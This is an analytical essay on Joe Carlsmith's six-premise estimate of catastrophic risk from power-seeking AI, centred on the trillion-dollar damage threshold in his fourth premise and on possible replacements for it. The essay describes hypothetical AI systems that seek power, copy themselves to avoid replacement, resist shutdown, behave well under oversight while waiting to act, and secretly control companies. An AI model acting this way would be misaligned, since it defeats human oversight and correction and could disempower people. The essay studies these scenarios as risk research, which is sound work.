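# Damage Thresholds in Estimates of Catastrophic Risk from Misaligned AI

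## The six-step argument and its damage threshold

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers worry that future systems could take power away from humans and keep it. To estimate how likely that is, some of them break the scenario into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. In such an estimate, a damage threshold is the amount of harm, in money or deaths, above which an event counts as high-impact. It separates failures that matter to the whole world from less serious ones, and anyone who uses a threshold must estimate the probability that AI systems will cross it.

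Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the best-known estimate of this kind, sets the damage threshold at $1 trillion. Carlsmith wrote the report while working on existential risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, and later cut it to less than half its length for an Oxford University Press volume, *Essays on Longtermism*. He is worried about an existential catastrophe, which he defines, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. Extinction would qualify, but so might a world in which people survive with no say over what happens. Carlsmith compares this loss of control to the position of chimpanzees, since humans as a group decide what happens to them even though no single human rules the planet.

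### The systems and the behaviour in question

The argument concerns only what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and the model of the world behind those plans is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over humans would do for it. AlphaGo plans in this sense, but its model covers only the game of Go, so it is not an APS system. Carlsmith deliberately set the capability bar low. He admits that it includes some systems that might pose little threat even in large numbers, and asks readers to remember this when they assign probabilities.

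Misaligned power-seeking is an AI gaining or keeping power, or trying to, in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. The clause about objectives excludes plain incompetence. Carlsmith is concerned with systems that resemble an employee who cleverly steals from the company, not one who gives a bad presentation. The clause about power excludes much more, including some very harmful misalignment. In his example, an AI running an electrical grid sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms because of a flaw in its objectives. This could be very harmful, but the system is not hacking into extra computers or resisting engineers who want to take back the grid, so humans can find the fault and fix it. A power-seeking system would work against them, which is why Carlsmith treats power-seeking as the most likely route from unintended AI behaviour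 to existential catastrophe. He expects it to be common among misaligned APS systems because power helps with almost any objective.

A system is practically PS-misaligned (PS means power-seeking) if it would seek power in misaligned ways on some input it actually meets once deployed. A system that would do so only on inputs it never meets still counts as practically PS-aligned.

### Six premises and their product

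The table below sets out the argument. All the events have to happen by 2070. The third column gives Carlsmith's 2021 credences (his subjective probabilities), and the last gives their running product.

| | Premise, in plain words | Credence, given the earlier premises | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
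| 3 | Building APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned is much harder than building ones that would be practically PS-misaligned but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking, taken together, grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

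Each credence after the first is a conditional probability: the probability of one step, given that the earlier steps are true. The multiplication depends on this. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second *in those cases where the first has happened*, and the same rule extends to six:

P(all six) = 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

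The 65% beside the fourth premise is conditional on the first three. It is Carlsmith's probability that misaligned AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 if people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find safe ones much harder to make than tempting unsafe ones. His unconditional probability that all four premises hold is the 13.5% in the last column.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad restates the argument's premises as unconditional claims and acknowledges the change. This does little harm for his purpose of examining whether AI systems would seek power at all. But multiplying unconditional probabilities for these premises would give the wrong answer, because the premises are far from independent. For example, if the third is false and safe systems are easy to build, high-impact failures become much less likely.

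Carlsmith would raise the 5% by a percentage point or two to cover catastrophes that do not fit the premises, such as power-seeking by systems too limited to count as APS. Using low-end and high-end values for the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations were salient to him. As a cross-check, he wrote a version with only three premises, which omits the trillion-dollar threshold and covers everything from deployment to existential catastrophe in a single step, to which he assigns 20%. The total again comes to about 5%, though he concedes that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

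In a note added in May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. In a talk that March, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he said his numbers had gone up "especially for premises two through five", though he had not settled on new ones. If the first and last premises kept their 2021 values, the four in between would have to multiply to more than 16%, up from 8%. Raising each of the four by a fifth of its value would roughly do that. So he probably now puts the fourth premise above 65%, but he gave no replacement figure, and 65% is still the number people discuss.

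### What the fourth premise requires

Carlsmith's definitions of an APS system and of misaligned power-seeking set no minimum amount of damage. He grants that some misaligned power-seeking, even by APS systems, is not especially harmful. One example, which he credits to Ben Garfinkel, is a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise does as humans tell it. The fourth premise adds a threshold by requiring that the systems seek power in "high-impact" ways, which Carlsmith explains as "say, collectively causing >$1 trillion dollars of damage", in 2021 dollars.

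The word "say" in the gloss marks a trillion dollars as an example of the high impact the premise requires, so on a natural reading a run of failures costing $900 billion would not make the premise false. Carlsmith put the figure more firmly in his 2022 talk ("I'm saying a trillion dollars of damage or more"), and people who repeat it tend to treat it as a cutoff. They have reason to, since a probability of "high-impact" failure means little until someone has decided roughly what counts as high impact.

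"Collectively" means that harm from different systems is added together, so no single AI has to do a trillion dollars of damage. Slightly more than a thousand incidents at a billion dollars each would be enough, even if the systems behind them neither cooperated nor knew of one another. Carlsmith describes the danger similarly elsewhere in the report, with small risks accumulating across many actors and deployment decisions until the uncoordinated misbehaviour of individual systems adds up to catastrophe.

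The rest of the sentence restricts which damage counts toward the total. The damage has to come from misaligned power-seeking, which excludes the blackout in the grid example, however expensive, and losses from a trading system that misjudged the market. Harm that people cause on purpose with obedient AI does not count either. The systems also have to be deployed, which for Carlsmith means that they have moved out of the laboratory and gained real-world influence. He acknowledges that this is often gradual, and he calls it "unintentional deployment" when a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence nobody meant to give it.

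The fourth premise can be true even if the power-seeking has no lasting success. Systems could do well over a trillion dollars of damage before humans shut them all down, in which case the fifth premise, human disempowerment, would be false. Carlsmith gives disempowerment only a 40% probability once the threshold is crossed, so he thinks humans would more likely than not avoid it. He sees "a very big difference" between damage on that scale, which he likens to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and nearly everyone losing power. He adds that things would look dire by the time the damage was that large.

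### Why 65%

Carlsmith's case for the fourth premise rests mostly on the earlier premises. If people badly want APS systems, and the versions they can easily build are misaligned but look good in testing, then somebody will probably deploy one. He expects the less responsible developers to go first and the others to follow to avoid falling behind. He is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change as a precedent. He also doubts that developers will suffer enough of the harm from failure to make them careful, particularly as the greatest harm would be to the long-term future.

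Against this he sets three considerations, which together make up the 35%.

Carlsmith uses "warning shot" to mean misaligned power-seeking by a comparatively weak system that humans notice and correct. Correcting a system means stopping it from gaining or keeping power. Correction can be trivial, as when a laboratory sees that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and switches it off, or very hard, as when a system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Weak systems are easier to correct and worse at foreseeing that humans will catch them, so he expects a good number of warning shots before any failure reaches the scale of the threshold. For the fourth premise to be true, the world must have seen these warnings and not responded adequately.

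He does not find that hard to imagine. A hasty fix can hide a problem without solving it. For example, a developer who penalises a system for lying may end up with one that avoids only the lies people can detect. More capable systems may also behave better when their overseers can see them, even if their objectives are no better, which would look like progress. Some developers may understand the danger and carry on anyway. Carlsmith points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and that governments were discussing it at the highest levels by the late 1960s. The aftermath of COVID-19 did not encourage him either. In the talk, he said people working to prevent the next pandemic had told him it was a disappointment.

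His second consideration is that the misaligned systems might be limited. A system that cares only about the next few minutes, or that is superhuman in only one narrow field, may seek power but be unable to do much damage with it. This is possible because the bar for counting as an APS system is low.

The third is that the people in a position to cause a failure costing trillions have strong reasons to avoid it. Markets would punish them, regulators would step in, and their own safety could be at risk. Elsewhere in the report, Carlsmith cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which he says cost an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But these incentives act on one company at a time, so they are weaker when the damage accumulates from many modest failures by many companies, none of which faces the prospect of a trillion-dollar mistake.

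Carlsmith gives no separate weights to the three, so it is impossible to say how far the 65% would move if, for instance, warning shots turned out to be rare. The 65% is a judgement about a loosely described event, as he acknowledges. He does not think he has stated the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, where someone must eventually rule on whether the predicted event occurred. For the fourth premise, that person would have to decide which losses count and whether flawed objectives caused them. Carlsmith notes that two people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, although one person can keep to a single interpretation through all six. He invites others to write more precise versions, but warns that a version can be too precise and leave out scenarios that ought to count.

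Readers who take up that invitation have to decide whether a trillion dollars is the right threshold, rather than ten billion or the point where governments start to lose control. They also have to decide whether to measure damage at all, since the concern is about power, and a system might gain a great deal of power without causing damage. If many systems contribute, readers need to choose which systems' damage to count and over what period. If they move the threshold, they also have to decide how much to change the 65% and the 40% on either side of it.

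## The case for a trillion-dollar threshold

Without a cutoff, the fourth premise would add almost nothing to the first three. Suppose a deployed system tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, as in Carlsmith's example of an easy correction, and its owner switches it off before anyone loses money. If the premise required only that some deployed APS system seek power in a misaligned way, this attempt would be enough to make it true.

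Without the threshold, the premise would be true almost by definition, because a practically PS-misaligned system is bound to seek power at some point after deployment. Under the third premise, such systems are already tempting to deploy, and it would take only one careless developer to deploy one. The premise would therefore have a probability close to 100%, and multiplying by it would barely change the product. The fifth premise would then have to account for all the uncertainty about whether the systems could do much with the power they sought.

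A high cutoff picks out the failures that people tried to stop and couldn't. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that deployed systems will steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that humans will still manage to contain them. After a serious incident, he also expects wider reactions, such as product recalls, new laws, changed safety standards and possibly international bans. He gives the example of nuclear power, where well-publicised accidents helped to reduce its use in countries such as the US. Reactions like these would usually have had time to work before damage reached a trillion dollars. Reaching that threshold would take fifty failures with the direct costs of the 737 MAX crashes, and governments and companies would have a chance to respond after each one.

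This argument is weaker for a single sudden failure. A system could conceivably do a trillion dollars of damage in a day, with no warning shots, and its owners could shut it down the next morning. That would show that somebody made a terrible mistake, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether people can correct AI systems once they know about a problem. The fourth premise covers both cases.

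The reason for using money is more practical, since Carlsmith adds together the harm from different systems and needs a unit that fits all of it. The routes to power he lists include theft, hacking, taking over automated factories and power grids, blackmail, and weapons. Counting incidents would give the Bitcoin wallet the same weight as a captured power grid, while counting deaths would miss theft and most sabotage. Governments and insurers have also long estimated the cost of disasters. NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, listed at least 323 US weather disasters from 1980 through 2021 that each cost at least a billion dollars after inflation, for a total of $2.195 trillion in 2021 dollars. Carlsmith's threshold is a little under half of that, or about two decades of such disasters at the average rate.

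### What the disaster figures include

Carlsmith compares the threshold with the costs of three disasters. In 2021 dollars, he puts Hurricane Katrina in 2005 at about $160 billion, the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident at about $770 billion, and Covid-19 at about $16 trillion in the US alone. A trillion dollars is therefore about six times the cost of Katrina, 1.3 times the cost of Chernobyl, and a sixteenth of the US cost of Covid. However, these estimates don't all include the same kinds of costs.

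The Katrina figure is the most straightforward. It mainly counts direct losses such as wrecked buildings, but NOAA also includes agricultural losses, payouts to individuals and federal disaster money for the states. It does not put a money value on deaths. Carlsmith's number may be slightly out of date. According to Guinness World Records' *Costliest tropical cyclone (inflation-adjusted)*, NOAA's estimate was $125 billion at the time, or $161.3 billion in 2017 dollars. In 2021 dollars that would be nearer $180 billion, which makes the threshold five and a half Katrinas instead of six, a difference that matters little.

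Carlsmith's figure for Chernobyl is probably an inflation-adjusted version of the roughly $700 billion that Samet and Seo (2016) estimated in *The Financial Costs of the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Disaster*. They reviewed twenty reports, found no overall total, and extrapolated one from national estimates. The government of Belarus had estimated its own damage at $235 billion over thirty years. Ukraine had estimated $198 billion over twenty-five, which they scaled up to about $240 billion over thirty. About ten million people had been exposed in some broad sense, roughly a third each in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia, so they tripled the national figure, assuming that Russia's costs were similar to the other two countries'. Samet and Seo call the result uncertain, but they think the evidence supports a total in the hundreds of billions.

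Most of that money has little to do with the reactor or the buildings around it. Samet and Seo conclude that indirect and long-term costs far exceed the immediate ones. A 2008 report by Benjamin Sovacool, which they list, covers only property damage and puts it at $6.7 billion, about a hundredth of their total. Ukraine's estimate includes $67 billion for a moratorium on new reactors at existing power stations, which was a political decision made after the accident. One breakdown of the Belarusian estimate includes $86 billion for "social protection of citizens". If much of this is compensation, most economists would leave it out, because compensation only moves money from one person to another.

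The Covid figure comes from two Harvard economists, Cutler and Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*. They wrote in October 2020, so it is a projection, and they assumed that the US would largely contain the virus by the autumn of 2021. Slightly under half of the total, $7.6 trillion, is output that the Congressional Budget Office expected the economy to lose over the following decade. The rest consists of money values for death and illness:

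- Premature deaths come to $4.4 trillion. Cutler and Summers started from about 200,000 deaths to date, added 250,000 for the next year, and raised the total by almost 40% for extra deaths from other causes. They valued each of the resulting 625,000 deaths at $7 million.
- Long-term illness among survivors comes to $2.6 trillion.
- Anxiety and depression come to $1.6 trillion, from 80 million additional people with symptoms, at $20,000 each for one year.

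The pandemic's estimated mental health cost alone exceeds Carlsmith's threshold. But an estimate of property damage like Sovacool's would have put the pandemic's cost close to zero, because a virus doesn't damage buildings.

For comparison, the last column of the table values the deaths in all three disasters at Cutler and Summers's $7 million each. Estimates of Katrina's death toll range from 1,400 to 1,800. For Chernobyl, the table uses the estimate in WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) of up to 4,000 eventual deaths from radiation.

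| Disaster | Carlsmith's figure | What makes up most of it | Deaths alone, at $7 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | $160 billion | Direct losses, mainly property | $10–13 billion |
| Chernobyl | $770 billion | Thirty years of indirect costs in three countries | Up to $28 billion |
| Covid-19 in the US | $16 trillion | Lost output, and values placed on death and illness | $4.4 trillion |

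Anyone estimating the probability of the fourth premise has to choose one of these ways of counting, and the choice can decide whether an AI failure passes the threshold. Suppose an AI system does modest damage and governments respond by banning a whole class of automated systems, which Carlsmith thinks possible after a frightening enough failure. If the cost of the ban counts, as the reactor moratorium did for Ukraine, it could easily push the total past a trillion dollars. The premise would then be true because people had corrected the problem vigorously, which is the opposite of what the threshold is meant to capture. Counting only property damage would leave out serious harm, such as an AI freezing a country's payment system for a month.

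The most sensible reading is probably to count direct losses, deaths and output lost to the disruption itself, but not precautions that people take afterwards. Even this is hard to apply, because much of the output lost to Covid came from people and governments trying to avoid infection, and Cutler and Summers do not separate that from the rest. Theft is also hard to classify, because stolen money still exists. But if an AI that nobody controls steals it, no human gains what the victims lost, so there is a good case for counting the theft in full.

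The comparisons also leave out the resistance that Carlsmith expects from power-seeking AI. He points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid being cleaned up. After a hurricane passes, the remaining work is repair, whereas AI systems that had done a trillion dollars of damage might still be gaining power.

### A trillion dollars in deaths, output and today's money

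Economists derive the value of a statistical life from how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying, not from a judgment of what a particular person's life is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay $70 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. At Cutler and Summers's value of $7 million, a trillion dollars corresponds to about 143,000 deaths. They call their figure conservative, since US environmental and health policy assumes about $10 million. At $10 million, the threshold is 100,000 deaths, and *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19* (Hammitt, 2020) likewise puts the value of preventing 100,000 Covid deaths at $1 trillion. The 200,000 Americans who had died of Covid by October 2020 were enough to pass the threshold at either value, before counting any lost output.

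These values are for the United States. Estimates for poorer countries are lower because people there can pay less to reduce a risk, so 143,000 deaths there might be valued at much less than a trillion dollars. Carlsmith does not say whether deaths should count towards the threshold or how to value them. His use of the Covid figure suggests that he would include them.

A trillion dollars was about 1% of world output in 2021 at market exchange rates, or roughly four months of ordinary growth. World output fell by about 3% in 2020. Cutler and Summers put the cost of Covid to the US at 90% of a year's GDP, which implies a GDP of about $18 trillion. US GDP in 2020 was about $21 trillion, so the share is closer to 77%. The US came through the pandemic with its government and most of its institutions working. A trillion dollars of damage spread across the world would therefore fall far short of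 disempowerment, and it makes sense that Carlsmith leaves so much uncertainty in the fifth premise.

Carlsmith sets the threshold in 2021 dollars. US consumer prices have risen by somewhat more than a fifth since then, so the threshold is now roughly $1.2 trillion. For comparison, Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters*, which continues NOAA's list, included 447 disasters by September 2026, with a total cost of more than $3.3 trillion in 2026 dollars.

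### A fixed sum in a growing economy

Adjusting for inflation keeps the purchasing power of the threshold constant, but it does not account for the world getting richer. If the world economy grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *t* years a threshold that began at 1% of world output is down to

share = 1% ÷ (1 + *g*)^*t*

If the world economy grew 3% a year until 2070, the end of Carlsmith's period, it would be about 4.3 times as large as in 2021, and the threshold would fall to 0.23% of output. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, which the world economy has never come near, output would grow nearly 14-fold in ten years, and the threshold's share of output would shrink by the same factor.

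This matters because damage tends to grow with the amount there is to damage. A system that can break into a bank steals more when the accounts are fuller, even if it is no more capable or harder to stop. Hurricane researchers have the same difficulty. As Guinness World Records notes, adjusting for inflation alone is a poor way to compare old storms with new ones, because land values, population and insurance have also changed. Some researchers therefore use "wealth normalisation", which estimates what an old storm would cost if it hit the same coast today. The value of a statistical life also tends to rise with income. If incomes quadrupled and the value rose in proportion, to $28 million, about 36,000 deaths would be enough to reach a trillion dollars.

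The effect is likely to be strongest in the cases the fourth premise covers. In many futures where the first three premises hold, AI will be doing a large part of the world's work, and the economy may be growing much faster than it does now. Someone who pictures a trillion dollars as a share of today's economy will imagine a more serious failure than the premise requires, and may give the premise too low a probability.

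One remedy is to define the threshold as a share of GDP, for example 1% of world output in the year before the damage begins. That would be about a trillion dollars in 2021 and, at 3% growth, about $4.3 trillion by 2070. The threshold uses output from before the damage because a catastrophe that shrank the economy would otherwise lower its own threshold.

But a threshold set as a share of GDP can also become too high. Suppose output rises fourteenfold, mostly in automated industries, while ordinary people become only slightly richer. One per cent of output would then be about $14 trillion. If each life is valued at $7 million, an AI failure could kill nearly two million people without reaching the threshold. A GDP share works best if human incomes grow along with the economy, and one worry about advanced AI is that they might not.

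Choosing between a fixed dollar threshold and a share of GDP makes little difference to forecasts over the next few years, since five years of 3% growth would only lower a fixed threshold from 1% of output to 0.86%. The choice matters a great deal for forecasts to 2070, and a share of GDP is the better measure for these, preferably alongside a death threshold that does not rise with output.

### An earlier pair of bounds

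Defining catastrophes by both deaths and dollars has a precedent in Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's introduction to their edited book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They excluded events on the scale of 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, and included events that cause 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, such as an influenza pandemic. They left everything in between vague and saw no need yet for a precise cutoff.

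Carlsmith's trillion dollars falls in that vague range, a hundred times above the lower bound and ten times below the upper one. The precedent supports separating large disasters from small ones by size, but it does not support his particular number. Bostrom and Ćirković, as editors, could leave the edges of their subject vague, whereas Carlsmith has to attach a probability to his event.

Both of their bounds equate to $1 million per death, a seventh of Cutler and Summers's figure. At that rate, a trillion dollars corresponds to a million deaths instead of 143,000. The same event can be above their lower bound in dollars and below it in deaths. Chernobyl's $700 billion in damage is far above the lower bound for damage, but its 4,000 deaths are below the lower bound for deaths.

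The fourth premise could likewise have a death threshold alongside its damage threshold, as some AI laws do with far smaller numbers, and count a failure that passed either one. Forecasters would then not have to put a dollar value on lives to decide whether a failure was large enough, and deaths in poor countries would count as much as deaths in rich ones.

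## The case for measuring power instead of damage

A death threshold would still measure harm, but Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems taking power. He contrasts the passive damage of an accident with the resistance of a power-seeking system, yet he sets the fourth premise's threshold for power-seeking as an amount of damage.

One objection is that damage is a poor measure of progress towards disempowerment. AI systems could do a lot of damage and end up with no power, or gain a lot of power while doing almost no damage. The table gives an invented case for each combination.

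| | AI systems keep no power | AI systems keep a lot of power |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 trillion of damage | Over ten years, AI systems rob 2,000 banks and companies, costing each an average of $600 million in repairs and lost business. People shut down every system within weeks. The damage comes to $1.2 trillion. | AI systems seize the power grids of several countries. The blackouts cost $3 trillion, and governments cannot get the grids back. |
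| Little or no damage | An AI system copies itself onto a rented server so that its owner cannot replace it. The owner finds the copy the next day and deletes it, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. | AI systems earn $2 trillion by selling useful services through companies that they secretly control. Their customers are happy, and nobody notices who is in charge. |

Damage and power give the same verdict on the copied system and the seized grids. They disagree about the robberies and the secret companies.

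The robberies make the fourth premise true, because misaligned systems sought power and together did more than a trillion dollars of damage. But people stopped every one of these systems, and humans are no closer to disempowerment than before the first robbery. They may be further from it if the robberies led to stricter laws and better security.

This only slightly weakens Carlsmith's argument. Two thousand robberies mean that developers kept deploying misaligned systems after 1,999 warnings, which is bad news even if every correction worked. The fifth premise is also meant to cover worlds like this one. There, Carlsmith leaves a 60% chance that humans avoid disempowerment, and some of that must come from cases where they contained all the damage.

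The secret companies are a bigger problem. If a forecaster treats a trillion dollars of damage as a strict cutoff, the fourth premise is false in the scenario with these companies. That scenario then adds nothing to the final probability, even if the companies later use their wealth to disempower everyone.

### How AI systems could gain power quietly

Carlsmith writes that an AI system could rely heavily on peaceful means to gain power, such as providing valuable goods and services. His list of ways for a system to get money includes investing and selling products as well as stealing. His examples of social influence include lobbying and steering scientific research towards technology the system could use. He also thinks misaligned systems might at some point operate in the open, with some humans supporting or tolerating them.

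None of this has to hurt anyone at the time. Competitors of the secret companies would lose sales, but economists don't normally count sales lost to a better rival as damage. It is still a problem because the designers never meant the systems to own companies, and the systems would resist giving them up.

Safety training could make quiet power-seeking more common. Carlsmith points out that developers might remove a system's most harmful tendencies, such as directly hurting people, and still leave it practically PS-misaligned in other ways. They would have good reason to start with those tendencies, since customers, courts and regulators notice injuries sooner than a gradual build-up of influence. The remaining power-seeking would do less damage per unit of power gained, so total damage would become a worse guide to the power gained as training improved.

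A misaligned system could also wait to seek power openly. Carlsmith argues that a system with long-term objectives may behave well long after deployment, because open power-seeking is not yet worth the risk that humans will notice and correct it. Suppose ten thousand such systems work faithfully for fifteen years and then all act in the same week. Damage would stay at zero until that week, and then the fourth and fifth premises would come true at almost the same time. The fourth premise would still cover this scenario, but nobody would have time to respond once damage crossed the threshold, and 40% would be much too low for the fifth premise in such a world.

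Damage by other systems might end the waiting. In Carlsmith's example, other misaligned systems disrupt civilisation so much that a well-behaved one stops finding cooperation worthwhile. The disruption would then matter partly because of what it made possible for the well-behaved systems, and its dollar cost would not capture that.

Carlsmith also considers cases in which humans know that a system has taken power but leave it in place, either because they cannot correct it or because doing so would require too great a sacrifice. A system might have made so many copies of itself that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. They might then compromise and share power with it. He thinks things would already be dire by then, and he doubts that the arrangement would last, since a system with long-term goals would keep trying to gain more power. But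 the recorded damage could be small because people chose not to fight. If they did shut down the internet, the damage would rise sharply even as the system lost its power.

### Power that humans hand over

The philosopher Ben Levinstein, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, wanted it to pay more attention to the possibility that humans voluntarily give AI systems power. Carlsmith discusses this at more length in a later essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* He defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which "rogue" AIs become the dominant actors on the planet while humans are sidelined or dead. Rogue AIs are those that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended. His definition of loss of control excludes cases where people hand over power without being manipulated or coerced.

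He still thinks such power matters, because it makes later rogue behaviour more effective. AI systems can sabotage a laboratory's cybersecurity more easily if they already do most of the security work, and they can coerce people more easily if they already run the police and the army. He describes a spectrum of scenarios. At one end, a system that a laboratory has locked down for safety tests escapes and takes over the world. At the other, AI systems already run the companies, courts, governments and armies when they go rogue, and humans are helpless to stop them. Near that second end, AI systems would gain nearly all their power before any misaligned power-seeking began. The last step might then do little damage, since humans would have little left to defend.

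In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a version with no last step, which they call gradual disempowerment. AI replaces people as workers, officials and creators of culture, and companies and governments that no longer depend on people have less reason to serve them. This can happen without a sudden jump in capabilities or any system seeking power against its designers' intentions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the resulting loss of human influence would be global and permanent, and could plausibly end in extinction. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the idea, treats this as the baseline outcome even if developers solve alignment, because people would keep granting AI more power in a vicious cycle.

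The fourth premise requires misaligned power-seeking, so it excludes gradual disempowerment in which no AI misbehaves, whatever the damage. Measuring power instead of damage would bring the scenario in only if the premise also dropped the requirement of misalignment, and the argument would then be about a different risk. Carlsmith says that he leaves out scenarios that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking. So gradual disempowerment is a reason to estimate another risk separately, and it is weak evidence against the trillion-dollar threshold. Mixed cases are possible, and if some of the systems deceived people or broke rules to keep the positions they had been given, their part in the outcome would count.

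### What a defender of the threshold can reply

The fourth premise already requires AI systems to seek power, and the damage figure only indicates how much power-seeking is required. Since Carlsmith introduces the trillion dollars with the word "say", a forecaster could reasonably count secretly building up $2 trillion as "high-impact" too. This reading lets the premise cover such cases without rewording, but it makes the premise harder to use, because forecasters would have to judge each case of hidden power-seeking separately. For example, they would have to decide whether an AI that secretly bought most of a country's newspapers had done something as serious as a trillion dollars of damage, and those who treated the figure as a cutoff would say no.

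Carlsmith can also reply that he calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds, because a catastrophe from power-seeking AI could happen even if some of the premises were false. His examples include systems that escape although nobody found them attractive to deploy, and systems that people build out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Quiet power gain also fits, though he does not mention it there. He would add a percentage point or two to his total for all such cases, and whether that is enough depends on how likely quiet takeovers are.

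He also writes that he would feel "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false. This is where he would really disagree with someone who prefers to measure power. Learning in 2060 that misaligned AI had never done close to a trillion dollars of damage would be excellent news if AI systems can rarely gain much power without causing damage. If they often can, it would mean very little, because systems that were waiting, or that secretly owned successful companies, would leave the same record.

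There is reason to expect most takeovers to be conspicuous. In his later essay, Carlsmith describes typical loss-of-control scenarios as "flagrant", meaning that they mostly involve a lot of actual or threatened violence or coercion, and almost everyone watching would see that something was going horribly wrong. Power gained quietly could also lead to open conflict, since people who discovered the secret companies would try to take them back. If the AI systems resisted, the damage could quickly pass a trillion dollars.

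That is enough to make the threshold a reasonable condition in a forecast, where it only matters whether the damage happens before 2070. It is a much weaker reason to monitor damage in the meantime, because in a takeover that is quiet until the end, the damage would appear only when it was too late to act.

### Possible replacements

A replacement would need to be something that people could observe, and on which they could agree afterwards.

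The most obvious measure of power is the amount of resources that misaligned systems control. In an online reply to a reader, Carlsmith gave a first-pass definition of "AI takeover" as any scenario in which AIs not directly descended from human minds (as simulations of human brains would be) end up with most of the power or resources. For the fourth premise, the share would have to be much smaller, perhaps 1% of the world's wealth or computing power.

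People could observe some of an AI system's power, because large data centres are hard to hide and chip factories cost billions of dollars. But Carlsmith expects that systems seeking power may use shell companies or impersonate humans, in which case the ownership records would show nothing unusual. It is also unclear when an AI "controls" something. An AI system that manages a pension fund makes decisions about billions of dollars, but the trustees still control the money if they can replace the system tomorrow.

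Agreement would also be difficult. A reader called Matthew, commenting on an online version of *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, imagined a society in which AIs gradually acquire the vast majority of wealth, political power and social status by lawful means. Most humans regard these AIs as people, and humans continue to thrive. This is an AI takeover under the resource definition, but it is not a loss of control under the definition in Carlsmith's essay, because no AI went rogue. It also involves no damage in the fourth premise's sense. Two definitions from the same writer classify this case differently, so a panel of forecasters would probably disagree about it too.

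Another disadvantage of measuring resources is that systems can gain control of them and lose it again, whereas damage can only accumulate. A forecaster would therefore have to specify how long misaligned systems must hold their 1%, since holding it briefly should presumably not be enough.

Another option is to measure whether humans can still correct the systems. The fourth premise could require that misaligned systems hold something important that people have tried and failed to take back. This comes closest to Carlsmith's concern, because he thinks of catastrophe as a failure of correction. A failed attempt is also fairly easy to observe. For example, a court or company orders a shutdown, and a month later the system is still running.

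Nobody knows whether humans can correct a system until someone tries. A system that is waiting for a better time to resist will look correctable, and will comply with small tests if that helps it keep its position. Correctability is also a matter of degree. If removing a system required shutting down the internet, humans could correct it in principle, but few people would find this reassuring.

One way to measure degrees of power is to estimate what it would cost to take the power back. That would be a few thousand dollars for the copied system in the table, and many trillions for a system spread across so many computers that people would have to shut down the internet. This method still uses a single unit, and it captures the shared-power cases that a damage total misses. But it requires estimating the cost of something that hasn't happened, and well-informed people could easily disagree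 about that by a factor of ten. Damage estimates are also uncertain, as the hundredfold gap between the property losses from Chernobyl and its estimated total cost shows, but they can at least draw on bills from past damage.

A third possibility is to borrow a definition of "loss of control" from policy. California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require developers to assess loss-of-control threats, so regulators and companies already have a reason to agree on a definition. The International AI Safety Report 2026 considers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside of anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. These might occur if systems could evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. This describes the worry well, but a forecaster would still need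 to add a minimum size and duration, because otherwise one uncontrolled agent on one server for an hour would count.

Apollo Research reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found that they vary widely. Some require the loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that there be no clear path to regaining control. Some implicitly include failures that already happen in current systems, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI. Under the loosest definitions, the fourth premise would already be true and would leave the product unchanged, as if it had no threshold. The strictest definitions come close to permanent disempowerment, which would make the fourth premise nearly the same as the fifth. Apollo Research proposes three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The middle grade fits the fourth premise best because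 it is worse than a lapse but short of a permanent loss.

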